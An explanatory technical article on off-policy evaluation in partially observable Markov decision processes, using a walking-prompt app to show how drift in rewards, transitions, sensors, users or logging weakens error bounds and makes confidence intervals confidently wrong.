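# Off-Policy Evaluation When a Deployed System Drifts from Its POMDP Model: Why Guarantees Weaken and How Drift Is Detected

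## What off-policy evaluation estimates and what the POMDP model assumes

Off-policy evaluation (OPE) estimates how well a decision-making rule would perform, using data collected under a different rule. It is part of both reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, and the statistics of medical treatment. People use it when testing the new rule would be slow, expensive or dangerous. Using the old data to evaluate the new rule requires a model of the system, and the usual models assume that the way the system works stays the same, although deployed systems do change.

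Each hour, a phone app that encourages people to walk either sends a prompt or sends nothing. The app records steps, the time of day and whether the person is driving. It doesn't record mood, which affects how much people walk and how they respond to a prompt. Hu and Wager (2023) use nearly the same example to motivate their analysis in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability*.

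A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action given what the app has observed. The reward is the number the designers want to be high, here 1 if the person walks during the hour and 0 if not. The value of a policy is the expected reward from following it, either per step or in total over a fixed number of steps (the horizon). Some definitions also discount later rewards. The target policy is the one whose value the designers want to know. The behaviour policy is the one that chose the actions in the app's log, and a trajectory is one continuous stretch of that log, such as one person's day.

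HeartSteps, one such app, sent messages encouraging people with newly diagnosed high blood pressure to sit less (Meng, Dempsey and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm*). It ran as a micro-randomized trial, a design that repeatedly randomizes whether each person receives a message. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) reviews this design. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system, ADAPT. In its planned 36-week trial with 75 participants, a learning algorithm chooses twice a day, Monday to Saturday, whether to send an activity suggestion. The reward is how people feel about exercise, which a survey measures at most once a week, so the algorithm has to estimate it between surveys.

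### A hidden state with fixed rules

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a tuple $(S, A, O, P, \Omega, R, d_0)$. Filled in for the app, with invented numbers, it looks like this:

- $S$, the hidden states: the person is either receptive or weary.
- $A$, the actions: prompt or silence.
- $O$, the observations: whatever the phone records.
- $P$, the transition probabilities: after a prompt, a receptive person stays receptive with probability 0.5 and otherwise becomes weary. After silence, a receptive person stays receptive. A weary person recovers within the hour with probability 0.3, whatever the app does.
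- $\Omega$, the observation probabilities: how likely each phone reading is in each state.
- $R$, the reward probabilities: a receptive person walks with probability 0.6 after a prompt and 0.3 without one. A weary person walks with probability 0.2 either way.
- $d_0$, the starting distribution: everyone begins the day receptive.

$P$, $\Omega$ and $R$ have no time index, so they stay the same throughout the day and from week to week.

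In a fully observed Markov decision process (MDP), the reward and the next observation depend on the past only through the present observation and action. The app would fit that description only if mood were recorded or did not matter. At the opposite extreme is a model-free process, in which the next observation and reward may depend in any way on the entire past. This is the safest assumption, but it makes evaluation hardest, because the number of possible action sequences doubles every hour and the difficulty grows exponentially with the horizon. In an MDP, the error can shrink like $1/\sqrt{nT}$ for $n$ people followed over $T$ steps, provided the two policies lead to similar enough situations. Hu and Wager place the POMDP in between, where longer records still reduce the error, but more slowly than in an MDP.

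A few hours of history can sometimes stand in for the missing mood, but not in general. Shi (2025) illustrates this in *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* with the tiger problem, a standard toy POMDP. A tiger sits behind one of two doors, and a player may open a door or listen, but listening points to the wrong door 15% of the time. The player can never be certain, however often they listen, so no fixed number of past observations can replace the hidden state. Treating the whole history as the state makes any process Markov, but Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that such a state may be far too large to use.

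### Reweighting the log

The basic OPE estimator is importance weighting. Write $\pi$ for the target policy, $\beta$ for the behaviour policy and $G_i$ for the total reward on trajectory $i$. The estimate is

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i\,G_i,\qquad \rho_i=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid o_{i,t})}{\beta(a_{i,t}\mid o_{i,t})}.$$

The importance weight $\rho_i$ is the probability of the logged actions under the target policy divided by their probability under the behaviour policy. Trajectories that the target policy would produce more often than the behaviour policy does count for more.

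Suppose the behaviour policy prompts with probability 0.5 each hour, the target policy would prompt with probability 0.8, and the horizon is two hours. A person who gets a prompt in both hours walks with probability 0.6 in the first hour. By the second hour, the person is still receptive with probability 0.5, so the probability of walking is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. The expected total over both hours is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.00. The same method gives the expected total for each of the other prompt sequences.

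| Hour 1, hour 2 | Probability, behaviour | Probability, target | Weight | Expected hours with a walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prompt, prompt | 0.25 | 0.64 | 2.56 | 1.00 |
| prompt, silence | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| silence, prompt | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| silence, silence | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.60 |

The plain average of the log tends to 0.84, the value of the behaviour policy. The weighted average, which can be computed without measuring mood, tends to (2.56 × 1.00 + 0.64 × 0.85 + 0.64 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.60) / 4 = 0.944, the value of the target policy.

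The reason is that the probability of a trajectory is a product of terms from the system (how mood moves, what the phone records, whether the person walks) and terms from the policy. The system's terms are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio and leave only the policies' probabilities. In *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021) prove that the resulting estimate is unbiased under partial observability, as long as the log contains the true action probabilities. But the system's terms cancel only if both policies face the same system, so importance weights can't correct for a change in the people.

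They are also noisy. Over a twelve-hour day, the weights in this example range up to 1.6 to the twelfth power, about 281. The largest weight goes to a day with a prompt every hour, which the behaviour policy produces once in 4,096 days and the target policy on about 7% of days. The usual measure of this noise is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted trajectories that would be as informative as the weighted ones. Here it is about one fortieth of the true number, so a thousand logged days are only as informative as about 25 equally weighted ones. Because an action cannot alter an earlier reward, a common variant weights each hour's reward only by the ratios up to that hour, which usually reduces the noise without adding bias.

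### What a confidence interval covers

Estimates this noisy are of little use as single numbers, so most OPE methods also produce a confidence interval. A 95% interval is a range computed from a log by a procedure that, if applied to many logs from the same system, should produce ranges that contain the true value at least 95% of the time. The interval's coverage is the share of those ranges that actually contain it.

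Some confidence intervals have proven coverage at any sample size. Those of Chandak and colleagues require independent trajectories, rewards within known limits, true action probabilities, and a behaviour policy that gives enough probability to every action the target policy might take. Their bootstrap version, which resamples the log to see how much the estimate varies, is often much tighter but has no guaranteed coverage. Other intervals are valid only as the amount of data grows. One popular type combines importance weights with a fitted prediction of future reward. Shi shows that it reaches its nominal coverage if the Markov assumption holds and the errors in both the fitted weights and the fitted prediction shrink faster than $N^{-1/4}$, where $N$ is the number of logged steps. *Minimax Value Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimization* (2020) warns practitioners not to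 take its intervals at face value, because they are valid only if a family of functions chosen in advance contains the right one, which the data cannot confirm. This warning applies to other intervals as well.

The "true value" here is the policy's value in the system that produced the log. When Chandak and colleagues simulated a recommender whose users' interests shifted over a thousand episodes, bands built for a fixed system failed to contain the next episode's returns.

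### The assumptions, and how the app can break them

A typical guarantee for OPE in a POMDP, such as Hu and Wager's, rests on five conditions:

- Stationarity: the transition, observation and reward probabilities do not change over time, either within the log or between the log and the day the target policy goes live.
- Overlap: the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action the target policy would take. In Hu and Wager's form, no action is more than $e^{\zeta}$ times as likely under the target policy as under the behaviour policy. In the example the largest ratio is 1.6, so $\zeta$ is 0.47.
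- Mixing: the starting state stops mattering after a while. Formally, start two copies of the system from different distributions and run the same policy on both, and the distance between them shrinks by at least a factor $e^{-1/t_0}$ per step, where $t_0$ is the mixing time.
- Known logging probabilities: the log records the probability with which the behaviour policy really chose each action.
- Ignorability: logged actions depend only on what the log contains, never directly on the hidden state.

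Weighting whole trajectories requires all of these conditions except mixing. Hu and Wager need mixing because they multiply only the most recent ratios, which keeps the weights small but works only if the influence of earlier events fades.

Suppose people get used to the app's prompts, so that a receptive person walks with probability 0.3 whether or not a prompt arrives. Only the reward probabilities have changed. The target policy's two-hour value drops from 0.944 to 0.56, but the estimate from the old log stays at 0.944, and more data from before the change would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. A change in transitions is harder to see. If every prompt instead makes a receptive person weary, the value falls to 0.81, even though prompts still work as well as before on anyone who is receptive.

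Changed transitions can also slow mixing. With the original numbers, the gap between a receptive start and a weary start shrinks to 45% of its size each hour under the behaviour policy, so the mixing time is about an hour and a quarter. If each mood instead carried over to the next hour with probability 0.99, the mixing time would be about 50 hours, and an estimate using weights from only the last few hours would mostly reflect how people felt under the behaviour policy.

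Observations can change because a sensor has changed. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) treats the case where a sensor reads the true state plus an offset that differs from one episode to the next. You can't separate the state from the offset using the reading alone. If a wristband starts to undercount steps, its data look the same as if the wearer had started to sit more, and a policy that prompts sedentary people will prompt the wrong ones. In HeartSteps, server errors kept step counts from reaching the cloud between 15 February and 9 April 2020, and Meng and colleagues had to exclude 272,592 decision times. They also found that the database had merged four reasons for not messaging someone, including a disconnected watch and a recent burst of activity, into a single yes-or-no flag.

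The user population can change even when each person follows the same $P$ and $R$ as before. If half of a new group of users start the day weary, the target policy's value is 0.72 instead of 0.944. Gazi and colleagues regard this kind of change as normal for health apps, where people in a new deployment may differ a good deal from those in the last one, and the technology and the relationships among the variables also shift within a few years.

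The logged probabilities can also be wrong, even when engineers wrote the logging policy themselves. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes failures in two trials, Oralytics for toothbrushing and MiWaves for cannabis use. When the algorithm failed in MiWaves, a backup sent prompts with probability 0.5. On that trial's first day, a mismatch in the participant list gave some people the treatment meant for others. In Oralytics, some participants received blank schedules. The teams documented these incidents so that later analyses could adjust for them. Without such a record, the estimate can be far off. If the walking app logs a probability of 0.5 while a bug makes the real one 0.25, the weighted estimate tends to 0.42 instead of 0.944, even though no one's behaviour has changed. One clue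 is that the weights then average 0.49 instead of 1.

Deliberate changes to the behaviour policy do less harm, because Chandak and colleagues' estimator allows a different policy for every trajectory. But they can remove the overlap that off-policy evaluation needs. HeartSteps sent messages at about 6% of the moments when it could have, and never to people who were already moving about, so its log can't be used to estimate how messages would affect them. ADAPT's algorithm keeps every action probability between 0.1 and 0.9. This limits each importance ratio to 10, but the limit on the product of the ratios over one week's twelve decisions is still a trillion.

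Ignorability holds by design when a random-number generator makes the choice. It would fail if the company hired coaches who sent extra prompts to people who sounded low on the phone. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who prescribes one drug mainly to wealthier patients. Those patients tend to do better on any drug, so the doctor's choices bias the medical log in the same way.

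When a logging policy depends on its own past actions, known action probabilities and overlap at each step are not enough to make a modest log informative. *Revealing After Overwriting* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) constructs two POMDPs, and the same target policy has value 1/4 in one and 3/4 in the other. The logging policy uses its own past actions, its probabilities are known, and every action has a reasonable chance. The two systems differ in one hidden bit, which the target policy preserves and the logging policy erases with probability 3/4 at each step. Evidence about the difference survives only on trajectories with no erasure, a share of $4^{-(H-1)}$ for horizon $H$. At a horizon of 12, with 800,000 trajectories, every estimator has an error above 1/8 with probability at least 3/8 on one of the two systems. This is a worst case, and real apps may be far from it.

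### Passive drift, active drift and plain misspecification

Drift is any change over time in the probabilities that govern a system. In the notation of *Breaking Feedback-Blindness* (2026), the fixed $P$, $R$ and $\Omega$ become $P_t$, $R_t$ and $\Omega_t$. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) classifies drift by its scope (which of these elements change) and its driver (what causes the change). Passive drift has outside causes, such as the arrival of winter or a phone update that silences notifications. Active drift comes from the policy's actions, and a hybrid of the two is common.

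The difference matters a great deal for OPE. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a toy robot that gets a reward of 8 a day for walking and 10 for running, but running wears out its motors and lowers the next day's reward for both. In a log made mostly of running, the reward for walking also falls from day to day. An analyst who attributes that decline to outside causes will forecast it even for a robot that only walks, although walking does no damage. The app has the reverse problem, because a log made at a prompting rate of 0.5 shows the fatigue that goes with that rate, and a target policy that prompts at 0.8 may cause fatigue nobody has yet recorded. ADAPT's causal diagram allows for this by having badly timed suggestions first lower a person's engagement, then the app's perceived usefulness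 a week later, and after that the person's feelings about exercise.

A prompt that tires someone need not count as drift, because weariness is already a hidden state in the app's POMDP and the prompt causes an ordinary transition under fixed rules. More generally, *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* shows that any MDP with drifting transitions or rewards is equivalent to a POMDP with fixed rules in which time is part of the hidden state. This recasting makes the model stationary but does not restore the guarantee, because the mixing assumption now fails. Methods for a single long record require that the system can return to its earlier states, and as Chandak and colleagues point out for public health data, nobody can revisit past years. They instead assume that the manner of change is itself fixed, so that past changes in performance can help predict future ones. If the changes are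 arbitrary, they note, it may be impossible to say anything useful about future performance.

A misspecified model is wrong from the start, even if the system never changes. Misspecification can look like drift in a log because, as Gazi and colleagues explain, data from a POMDP with fixed rules will seem to depend on history and to shift over time. In the app example, $P$ and $R$ are constant, yet under the behaviour policy people walk after 60% of prompts in the first hour, 50% in the second, and eventually about 42%. An analyst whose model leaves out mood would see the prompts' success rate fall by nearly a third over a day and might well call it drift. The right repair would be to add mood to the model as a hidden state and keep the old data. If the prompts really had stopped working, the old data would no longer describe the current system.

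## Theory: how a change in the system breaks an error bound

Hu and Wager's error bound is useful for seeing how drift affects a guarantee because it has separate numbers for mixing, overlap and the amount of data. A change in the system can make one of those numbers wrong, or leave them all correct but make the estimate out of date.

### The estimator and its window

To keep the weights small on long records, Hu and Wager multiply only the ratios for the current step and the $k$ steps before it. Their estimator, partial-history importance weighting, is

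$$\hat V(\pi;k)=\frac{1}{n(T-k)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=k+1}^{T}\left(\prod_{s=0}^{k}\frac{\pi(a_{i,t-s}\mid o_{i,t-s})}{\beta(a_{i,t-s}\mid o_{i,t-s})}\right) r_{i,t},$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is person $i$'s reward at step $t$. It estimates the long-run average reward per step, not the total over a fixed horizon.

On average, the weighted reward at step $t$ equals the expected reward from following the behaviour policy until $k$ steps earlier and the target policy since then. If the influence of earlier steps fades within $k$ steps, this is almost the same as the expected reward from following the target policy throughout.

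In the walking app, each extra hour of history that you weight removes 70% of the remaining error. The target policy yields 0.346 walks an hour in the long run, with people receptive 43% of the time, against 55% under the behaviour policy. If you weight only the current hour ($k=0$), the estimate tends to 0.386, because it combines the target policy's prompts with the moods that the behaviour policy produced. It tends to 0.358 with $k=1$, 0.349 with $k=2$ and 0.347 with $k=3$.

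The error that remains however much data you collect is the bias. Hu and Wager prove that it is at most

$$2M_1e^{-k/t_0},$$

where $M_1$ is a limit on the size of the expected reward in any situation and $t_0$ is the mixing time. A longer window costs precision, though. Apart from a term that is usually tiny, their limit on the variance is

$$\frac{e^{\zeta k}}{n(T-k)}\,(M_2+2M_1^2),$$

where $M_2$ limits the expected squared reward and $\zeta$ measures overlap as before. So each extra step in the window multiplies the bias limit by $e^{-1/t_0}$ and the variance limit by $e^{\zeta}$.

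Suppose $M_1=1$, $M_2=2$, $\zeta=\ln 2$ (no action is more than twice as likely under the target policy as under the behavior policy) and there are 100,000 weighted rewards. With a mixing time of 3 and a window of 8, the bias is at most 0.14 and the standard deviation at most 0.10, so the root-mean-square error is at most about 0.17.

| Window $k$ | Bias limit, $t_0=3$ | Limit on standard deviation | Total error limit, $t_0=3$ | Total error limit, $t_0=6$ |
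|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 1.03 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.49 |

The best window roughly equalizes squared bias and variance, which gives

$$k=\frac{t_0}{t_0\zeta+2}\,\log(C_0\,nT),\qquad C_0=\frac{4M_1^2}{M_2+2M_1^2}.$$

Here $C_0$ is 1 and the best $k$ is about 8.5. With this $k$, the mean squared error shrinks at the rate $(nT)^{-2/(t_0\zeta+2)}$. Halving the root-mean-square error therefore requires $2^{t_0\zeta+2}$ times as much data, which is about 17 times in this example. In an MDP where errors shrink like $1/\sqrt{nT}$, four times as much is enough.

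The last column of the table shows how much the error limit depends on the mixing time. If an analyst picks a window of 8 believing that $t_0$ is 3 when it is really 6, the same formula gives an error limit of 0.54 instead of 0.17. Lengthening the window to 11 brings the limit down only to 0.43, and halving the error now takes 71 times as much data. Hu and Wager say that sharp limits on the mixing time are hard to get.

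They suggest using Lepski's method to choose the window from the data instead. It computes an interval for every window length, starts from the longest, and shortens the window for as long as all the intervals so far share a common point. In their simulation over 300 steps, the best window grew from 3 to 5 as the number of people rose from 100 to 900. At shorter windows most of the error was bias, so adding people hardly reduced it. Lepski's method can adjust the window for slow mixing in the log, but not for a slowdown that starts after the log ends.

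### Why no other estimator escapes the rate

Hu and Wager also prove that, under the same assumptions, no estimator can beat this rate in the worst case. They construct two systems that are hard to tell apart from the log but give the target policy different values.

In both systems, the hidden state is a position on a ladder. A treated person moves up one rung with probability $e^{-1/t_0}$ and otherwise drops to the bottom. An untreated person always drops to the bottom. The target policy always treats, while the behaviour policy treats with probability $e^{-\zeta}$, here one half. Rewards are noise with mean zero on every rung except the top, where the mean reward is $+\Delta$ in one system and $-\Delta$ in the other.

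Suppose the ladder has nine rungs and the mixing time is 3. Reaching the top takes eight treatments in a row, so only about 390 of 100,000 logged steps carry any information about $\Delta$. Even on those steps, the person is at the top only 7% of the time, and the log doesn't record when. A longer ladder makes the difference harder to detect but also makes it matter less to the target policy. The ladder length that makes estimation hardest depends on the amount of data, and solving for it gives the exponent in the rate.

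The upper and lower bounds have the same exponent but different constants. At 100,000 steps, the upper bound is 0.17 and the lower bound is about 0.01, if that record is long enough for the lower bound's theorem to apply. The actual error could fall anywhere between them, or below the lower bound in an easier system. Part of the difficulty comes from the hidden state. If the log recorded the rung, the ladder would be an MDP with a state to which the system can reset at any step, and Hu and Wager prove a faster rate for such MDPs. Halving the error would then take about 8.5 times as much data instead of 17 times.

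### Drift during logging and drift after it

If the system changes while the log is still growing, the bound itself can be false. Hu and Wager's proof assumes that every step follows the same rules, so that there is a single long-run value to estimate. Suppose the app's prompts stop working halfway through the log. The target policy's long-run value then falls from 0.346 to 0.243, and the estimate tends to 0.294, which is wrong by 0.051 for either half. With the app's constants, a five-hour window and 10,000 weighted rewards, the formula gives an error bound of 0.043, which is smaller than the actual error. As the log grows, the bound shrinks to zero but the error stays the same.

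Drift can also make the estimate much less accurate without changing the policy's value. Suppose moods come to change a tenth as often, so that a prompt makes a receptive person weary with probability 0.05 instead of 0.5, and a weary person recovers with probability 0.03 instead of 0.3. The target policy still keeps people receptive 43% of the time in the long run and still yields 0.346 walks an hour. But on a log from the slower system, the estimate with a window of $k=3$ is 0.378, an error about thirty times as large as before. Anyone who had chosen that window using older data would have no reason to suspect the larger error.

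A shock that affects everyone at once, such as a heatwave or a faulty phone update, further undermines the error bound. The variance limit shrinks as the number of people grows because their random fluctuations are independent and tend to cancel. The effect of a shared shock doesn't cancel, however many people are in the study.

Drift that begins after logging is a different problem. The bound remains a true statement about the system that produced the log, and everything an analyst can check in that log (the average weight, the effective sample size, the agreement between windows) looks exactly as it would have without the change. The error that now matters obeys

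$$|\hat V-V_{\text{new}}|\;\le\;|\hat V-V_{\text{old}}|+|V_{\text{old}}-V_{\text{new}}|,$$

and Hu and Wager's theorem limits only the part about $V_{\text{old}}$. Re-analysing the old log can't help with the rest.

### How more data makes the interval confidently wrong

A fixed shift in value does surprisingly little harm to a wide confidence interval and almost total harm to a narrow one. Suppose the estimate is normally distributed around the old value with standard error $s$, and drift has moved the value by $b$. The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus $1.96s$, then contains the new value with probability

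$$\Phi\!\left(1.96-\frac{b}{s}\right)-\Phi\!\left(-1.96-\frac{b}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Only the ratio of the shift to the standard error matters. For a shift of 0.05, about what the app suffered in the half-and-half log, the results are:

| Amount of old data | Standard error | Half-width of the interval | Coverage of the new value | Root-mean-square error |
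|---|---|---|---|---|
| original log | 0.05 | 0.098 | 83% | 0.071 |
| 4 times as much | 0.025 | 0.049 | 48% | 0.056 |
| 16 times as much | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 2% | 0.052 |

With four times the data, the interval reaches almost exactly as far as the value has moved, so it contains the new value only when the random error happens to point the right way. With sixteen times the data it hardly ever does. (The standard error halves with each fourfold increase here because the window stays fixed. The factor of 17 in the earlier example includes the cost of lengthening the window to reduce the bias.)

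The last column shows that the estimate's typical error falls slightly with more data, towards 0.05. The stated uncertainty, however, shrinks towards zero. The larger log is therefore better for an analyst who wants a rough number, but much riskier for one who will deploy the policy only if the whole interval lies above some threshold.

Window bias works the same way even when nothing drifts. Hu and Wager's large-sample interval describes the estimator's spread around its own average rather than around the policy's value, so it omits the bias. In the example with a window of 8, if the bias and the standard deviation were both at their limits, a nominal 95% interval would cover the true value only about 72% of the time.

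The obvious repair is to widen the interval to allow for drift. If the value has moved by at most $b$, the estimate plus or minus $1.96s+b$ has at least 95% coverage, but $b$ is hard to find. For a shift of up to 0.05 and the largest log in the table, the half-width would be 0.075 instead of 0.025, and no amount of old data would bring it below 0.05.

### How small changes add up

People who know a system well can more easily judge how much its probabilities might change from one step to the next than how much a policy's value might change. A standard argument shows that a limit on the change in probabilities implies a limit on the change in value.

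The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1. Suppose that drift changes the joint distribution of the next hidden state and observation by at most $\varepsilon$ in this distance at every step, whatever the current state and action. Suppose also that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that drift does not change how they depend on the state and action.

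Now imagine running the old system and the drifted one side by side, from the same start and under the same policy, with their random draws matched so that they agree as often as possible. While the two histories are identical, the policy gives every action the same probability in both, and the next step differs with probability at most $\varepsilon$. After $t$ steps the runs have therefore parted with probability at most $t\varepsilon$. Once they have parted, the worst that can happen is that one earns 1 per step and the other earns 0. Adding this up over $H$ steps, the first of which is unaffected, gives

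$$|V_{\text{old}}-V_{\text{new}}|\;\le\;\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}t\,\varepsilon\;=\;\frac{\varepsilon H(H-1)}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $H=50$, the limit is 12.25 out of a possible 50. A change of one percentage point per step could therefore account for about a quarter of the largest possible reward, yet it would be hard to notice in a log of ordinary size. *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control* (Kara and Yüksel, 2018) proves the accumulation step for POMDPs with a fixed observation model. This step holds for any policy, including one that uses the whole observation history.

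The sum is a little too pessimistic, because it keeps charging for runs that have already parted. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, correct this for MDPs by tracking the probability that the two systems still share. The shared part is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$ after $t$ steps, so the limit becomes

$$H-\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^H}{\varepsilon},$$

or 10.5 in the example. The argument carries over to a POMDP if you treat the whole history, hidden states included, as the state. The correction matters more over long horizons. If later rewards count less by a factor of 0.99 per step, the largest possible value is 100. For the same $\varepsilon$, the older result (the simulation lemma) then limits the change in value to 99, which says almost nothing, while Lobel and Parr's limit is about 50.

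Lobel and Parr use a two-state system to show that no smaller limit is possible without further assumptions. One state gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives 0, and at first the system never changes state. Drift then adds a small probability of moving from the first state to the second at each step. In the app, this could represent people who start deleting it with probability 0.01 per hour and never reinstall it. The expected total reward from one person over 50 hours then falls from 50 to 39.5.

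This is a worst case because the damage is permanent. If the system mixes, the effect of each deviation fades. Writing $d_t$ for the total variation distance between the two systems' states after $t$ steps, a policy that acts only on the current observation satisfies

$$d_{t+1}\;\le\;e^{-1/t_0}\,d_t+\varepsilon .$$

The distance is therefore at most $\varepsilon/(1-e^{-1/t_0})$, which is roughly $\varepsilon t_0$ when mixing is slow. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $H=50$, the total bound falls from 12.25 to 1.64 for a mixing time of 3, 2.83 for 6, and about 9.1 for 50. Once the horizon is much longer than the mixing time, the bound grows in proportion to the horizon instead of its square. Only one of the two systems needs to mix at this speed, so the calculation can use the old system's mixing time if it is known.

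Real changes may have a much smaller effect than the bound allows. If the probability that a weary person recovers drops from 0.30 to 0.29, the app's long-run value under the target policy falls by 0.003 walks an hour. The mixing argument gives an upper limit of 0.014, because it covers cases where the two moods differ by a full walk an hour. Here they differ by about a third of a walk an hour.

### When a small change in the model means a small change in value

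These limits shrink to zero with $\varepsilon$, so over a fixed horizon a tiny change in the probabilities always means a tiny change in value. The long-run average, however, can change sharply. In Lobel and Parr's leaking system, it is 1 with no leak and 0 with any leak, because a leak eventually leads to the state with no reward. Hu and Wager's mixing assumption excludes such systems. Without it, their long-run value could jump after a change too small to measure.

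It is also harder to define a small change in systems with continuous states. A system that used to move to exactly 1 and now moves to exactly 0.999 has changed completely in total variation, because the two outcomes are different events, but most people would call the change tiny. Weak convergence fits this intuition better, since it treats distributions as close if they give nearly the same average to every bounded continuous function. However, values need not vary continuously with the system under weak convergence.

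Kara and Yüksel give an example in which a small change in the system greatly changes a policy's cost. The system starts at 1. From 1 or −1, it jumps to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and from anywhere else it goes to 0 and stays there. A controller with a useless sensor guesses the state at each step, and its cost is the squared error. After the start, the best guess is always 0, which costs 1 per step, or 9 in total when later costs are discounted by 0.9 per step. If the jumps land at 0.999 and −0.999 instead, the system is no longer at exactly 1 or −1 after the first jump, so it then moves to 0 and the costs stop. The total is about 0.9. The best policy is the same in both systems, so a shift of 0.001 cuts the cost of one fixed policy by a factor of ten.

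Such jumps depend on rules that treat one exact point differently from its neighbours. Kara and Yüksel prove that the jumps cannot happen when costs are bounded and continuous, the action set is compact, and both systems' transitions vary smoothly with the state and action and converge in a suitably uniform way. They also require the distribution of sensor readings to vary continuously, in total variation, with the state. A perfectly sharp threshold violates this last condition, but a sensor whose noise has a continuous density can meet it.

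A small change in the starting distribution can also cause a jump. *Robustness to Incorrect Priors in Partially Observed Stochastic Control* (Kara and Yüksel, 2018) gives an example in which a sensor reports the true state half of the time and otherwise drops out and reports 0. If the state is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a reading of 0 may be a real zero or a dropout, and the smallest achievable average squared error is 1/6. If the lower state moves from 0 to 0.001, a reading of 0 can only be a dropout, and the smallest achievable error falls to about 1/8. The paper gives the limit as 3/16, which appears to be an arithmetic slip. Only a controller that knows about the shift can achieve the lower error, so the jump is in the best policy's performance.

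Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2025), in *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control*, go beyond continuity and give rates. They study the belief, which is the probability of each hidden state given the observations and actions so far. Let $d_T$ and $d_Q$ be the largest changes in the transition and observation probabilities, in total variation on a scale from 0 to 2. Under conditions on both models, the best achievable long-run cost moves by at most

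$$\frac{K_1}{1-K_2}\cdot\frac{3D}{2}\,(d_T+d_Q).$$

Here $K_1$ measures how steeply costs vary with the state, $D$ is the largest distance between two states, and $K_2$, which must be below 1, measures how much of a difference between two beliefs can remain after an update. Halving the change in the probabilities halves the bound. They prove a similar linear bound for a fixed policy with discounted costs, which is closer to what OPE needs.

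Whether $K_2$ is below 1 depends on the sensors as well as the transitions. In the app, it is enough that the distributions of phone readings in the two moods share at least 79% of their probability. Vague readings help because informative ones can move two slightly different beliefs in very different directions. If the moods share 90% of their reading probability, $K_2$ is at most 0.84, and a change of 0.01 in one transition probability can move the best long-run value by at most 0.075 walks an hour. This bound is rigorous but loose, many times larger than the effects computed above for a simple policy.

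Demirci and colleagues also show that a very small change can alter how much a sensor reveals about the state. One of their sensors is useless because its readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the state. If that range is divided into a thousand thin strips, and one state produces readings only in the even strips and the other only in the odd ones, the sensor identifies the state perfectly. Yet the new distribution of readings can be obtained from the old one by moving readings about a thousandth on average. A small change can also make an informative sensor useless. Suppose a sensor reports only whether the state is at least one half, and the system alternates at random between 0 and exactly one half. A tiny drop in the upper value then makes every report identical. A wristband that classifies each hour as active or sedentary would have this weakness for anyone close to its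 cutoff. Both changes are large in total variation, but not in measures based on how far readings move.

After drift, a policy that acts on beliefs usually keeps computing them with the old model, so it acts on wrong beliefs in a system that has also changed. Demirci and colleagues show that the expected error in the belief is at most the error from one wrong update plus $K_2$ times the previous error. In the long run, it is therefore at most $1/(1-K_2)$ times the error from a single update, or 6.25 times in the app example.

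A wrong starting belief does less lasting harm than a changed transition probability, because the mistake happens only once, while a changed transition probability keeps producing errors for as long as the policy runs. Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, give conditions under which the belief's expected error shrinks by a constant factor at every step, provided the wrong belief doesn't rule out a starting state that can really occur. In the app, with readings that are 90% alike, the factor is at most 0.77 an hour. A change in the users' actual starting states also has an effect that fades. If half of the users start the day weary, the target policy loses at most 0.24 expected walks over any horizon, nearly all of them in the first two hours.

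### Identical logs, different futures

All of these limits assume a known bound on how much the system can change. The log can't provide that bound for the period after it ends, as a simple argument shows.

In two hypothetical worlds, the app behaves identically through the last logged hour. In the first, it continues as before, and the target policy is worth 0.944 walks over two hours. In the second, prompts stop working the next morning, and the policy is worth 0.56 walks. Every possible log has the same probability in both worlds, so any estimator has the same distribution of estimates in both. Its average absolute error must therefore be at least 0.192 walks, half the gap between the two values, in at least one world.

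The same limit applies to intervals. If a procedure must cover 0.944 at least 95% of the time in one world and 0.56 at least 95% of the time in the other, its interval must contain both numbers on at least 90% of logs. On those logs the interval is at least 0.384 wide, whether the log covers a hundred people or a hundred million. If anything could happen after the log ends, the only safe interval would be close to the whole range from 0 to 2.

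Hu and Wager's lower bound and the construction by Luo and colleagues also compare two systems, but in both cases the systems' logs differ slightly, so one can tell them apart with enough data. When two possible futures diverge only after logging ends, the log contains no evidence of which one will occur, so collecting more of the same data can't help.

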